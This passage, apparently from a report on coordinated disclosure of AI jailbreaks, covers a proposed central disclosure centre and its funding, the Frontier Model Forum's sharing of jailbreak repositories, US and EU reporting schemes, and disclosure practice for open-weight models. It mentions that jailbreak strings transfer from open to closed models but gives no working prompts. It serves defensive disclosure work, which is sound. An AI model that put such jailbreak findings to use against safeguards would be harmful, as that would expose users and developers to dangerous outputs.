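This would spare the teacher eight sets of paperwork and let someone with no product to protect or paper to publish decide whether to wait. The slowest developer would still be slow, but the centre could compare its request for more time with the progress of the other seven, which the teacher can't do. The centre could also gradually build a list of which apps use which models, information the teacher doesn't have.

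The centre could not force a developer to act. Its files would also attract attackers, as FLARE-AI's team feared would happen with any central store. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who questioned the Fable 5 jailbreak, makes the same objection to a US government scheme for software. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she asks why anyone would hack a thousand software projects one by one if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". A centre could reduce the danger by deleting working prompts once every developer had a fix.

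### Who would pay for it

CERT/CC is the closest thing to such a centre, and it depends heavily on CISA for money. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the funding for enough analysts to handle Gold Eagle, the government's new scheme. Experts fear that reports could wait for weeks or months.

CISA also has problems. The president's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have cut $495 million and 1,083 jobs from the agency, nearly 30 per cent of its workforce, according to TechTarget. In October 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

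CISA has also moved its own casework off CERT/CC's platform, VINCE. On 17 September it launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (SC Media, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2026). The promised improvements include better support for cases with many parties, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Finders can still reach CERT/CC through VINCE, but CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* states that CISA will accept reports only through VINCE-NT after 17 November 2026. A finder who uses the wrong platform may wait for a reply from an agency that never received the report.

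The CVE programme nearly stopped in April 2025, when its US government contract was about to expire. MITRE, which manages the programme's catalogue of vulnerabilities, said it would add no new entries if the contract lapsed and that the website would eventually close, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA extended the contract at the last minute. By then, some of the programme's board members had announced a separate foundation to run it because they were worried about a resource used worldwide "being tied to a single government sponsor", according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Security specialists were still raising this concern in February 2026, in ITPro's *The CVE system isn't working*.

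AI developers could pay instead. If a centre needed 25 people, and each cost $250,000 a year including salary, equipment and a share of the cost of biology specialists, the total would be $6.25 million a year, or about $780,000 for each of eight developers. These figures are invented, but even several times as much would be a small expense for a large developer.

Keeping the centre independent would be harder. It would have to refuse extensions to the companies that fund it, and one of them could respond by withdrawing its money. CISA says the CVE programme needs "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship", and a centre for AI flaws surely does too. Government funding also has problems. A Chinese developer may not trust a body that the US government funds, and a European one may worry that the next budget will cut the funding. The safest arrangement would probably combine money from several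 governments with compulsory fees from developers, fixed for some years ahead so that no single funder could close the centre by withdrawing. Nobody appears to have offered to set this up.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Large developers already exchange some of this information privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into a model; and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company may use what it receives only for safety and security, for example to improve its filters or test its own models.

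In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared whole repositories of jailbreaks. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says this helped members improve their safeguards, but doesn't give figures for how many jailbreaks they shared or fixed. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complains that outsiders can't see whether or how the agreement will be enforced, because its full text isn't public.

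The agreement would have covered the makers of five of the eight chatbots in the CERT/CC case, but not DeepSeek, Mistral or X, which weren't members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would help most if it started with companies that have few safety staff. The teacher can't use the agreement herself. She can report to one member and hope that it tells the other five, but she can't check whether it did.

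Legal worries may limit what companies pass on. A US law of 2015 protects companies that share information on cyber threats from some lawsuits and antitrust claims. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A jailbreak for biological questions probably would not count as a cyber threat under that law.

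### What governments offer a finder

Three recent government measures deal with the reporting of flaws. None of them clearly gives an outside finder a right to a reply.

| Measure | Does it cover jailbreaks? | Route for an outside finder | Right to a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clearinghouse (Gold Eagle) | It was designed for software vulnerabilities | Yes, through VINCE | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, if they add to large-scale risks | Mainly for evaluators whom a developer accepts | No, but it limits delays to publication |
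| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Only if they count as vulnerabilities in a covered product | Yes, through national response teams | No |

The US clearinghouse comes from section 2(d) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026. The section directs the Treasury to form a body, with the AI industry as a voluntary partner, to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", check them and help distribute patches. It doesn't mention flaws in models. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported the clearinghouse's launch on 14 July as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. The clearinghouse concentrates on open-source software.

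Anyone can submit a report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. If the teacher's prompt made a chatbot leak another user's files, her report would fit well. A jailbreak that only produces dangerous answers probably wouldn't, although CERT/CC's 2025 note shows that VINCE has taken such cases. Section 5(c) of the order rules out any enforceable right, so nobody could sue over an unanswered report.

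In July 2026, CISA and four allied agencies advised vendors to acknowledge reports, ideally within two or three business days, and to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes. The advice isn't binding on companies, and CISA itself had just fallen short of it. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes a researcher who found CISA's access keys in a public code repository. Nine of his e-mails went unanswered, and the agency learned of the problem when a reporter called.

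The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives finders more protection. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to give independent evaluators access and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. A university group that a developer has accepted as an evaluator therefore has a fairly strong position, but the teacher, who hasn't applied to be an evaluator, may not count as one. The code also requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but this doesn't cover a jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

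The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include much of the software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72. From December 2027, it must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address. The act lets anyone report a vulnerability to a national response team or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without going through the manufacturer. But a chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside the act, and it is unclear whether a way of getting forbidden answers from a chatbot counts as a vulnerability under the act.

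### Open-weight models

The arrangements so far mostly depend on somebody being able to fix the flaw. Nobody can fix it in downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a finder has to consider who can reduce the harm.

The developer should still hear first, because it can retrain the next version and warn the users it knows. The companies that run the model for others should hear next, because they can add a filter. If ten of them serve 60 per cent of the model's users, ten private messages could protect more people than the developer can. Websites that distribute the model are also worth telling, because they can put a warning on the download page and may know which other models people have built from the original. Those models often keep the original's weaknesses.

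The finder should also try the jailbreak on hosted models. The strings that Zou and colleagues found on open-weight models also worked on closed ones. A finder who publishes because nobody can patch the open-weight model may therefore expose several others that developers could have fixed within days.

There are good reasons to tell the public something. People choosing a model need to know how easily its safeguards fail, and a developer that expects embarrassment may test the next version more thoroughly. Waiting could also go on indefinitely. Publication at least makes the finding easy to check, since anyone can run the same weights years later.

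The case against publishing the prompt itself is stronger, for the reasons discussed with the exposure model. A finder can get most of the benefit by publishing the result without the key details, roughly as Mindgard did with Moonshot's Kimi. She could also describe the kind of filter that stops the jailbreak, after giving the companies that run the model a few weeks to install one. Any longer embargo should have a specific purpose, such as allowing time to release a retrained version, and should end once that purpose is met.
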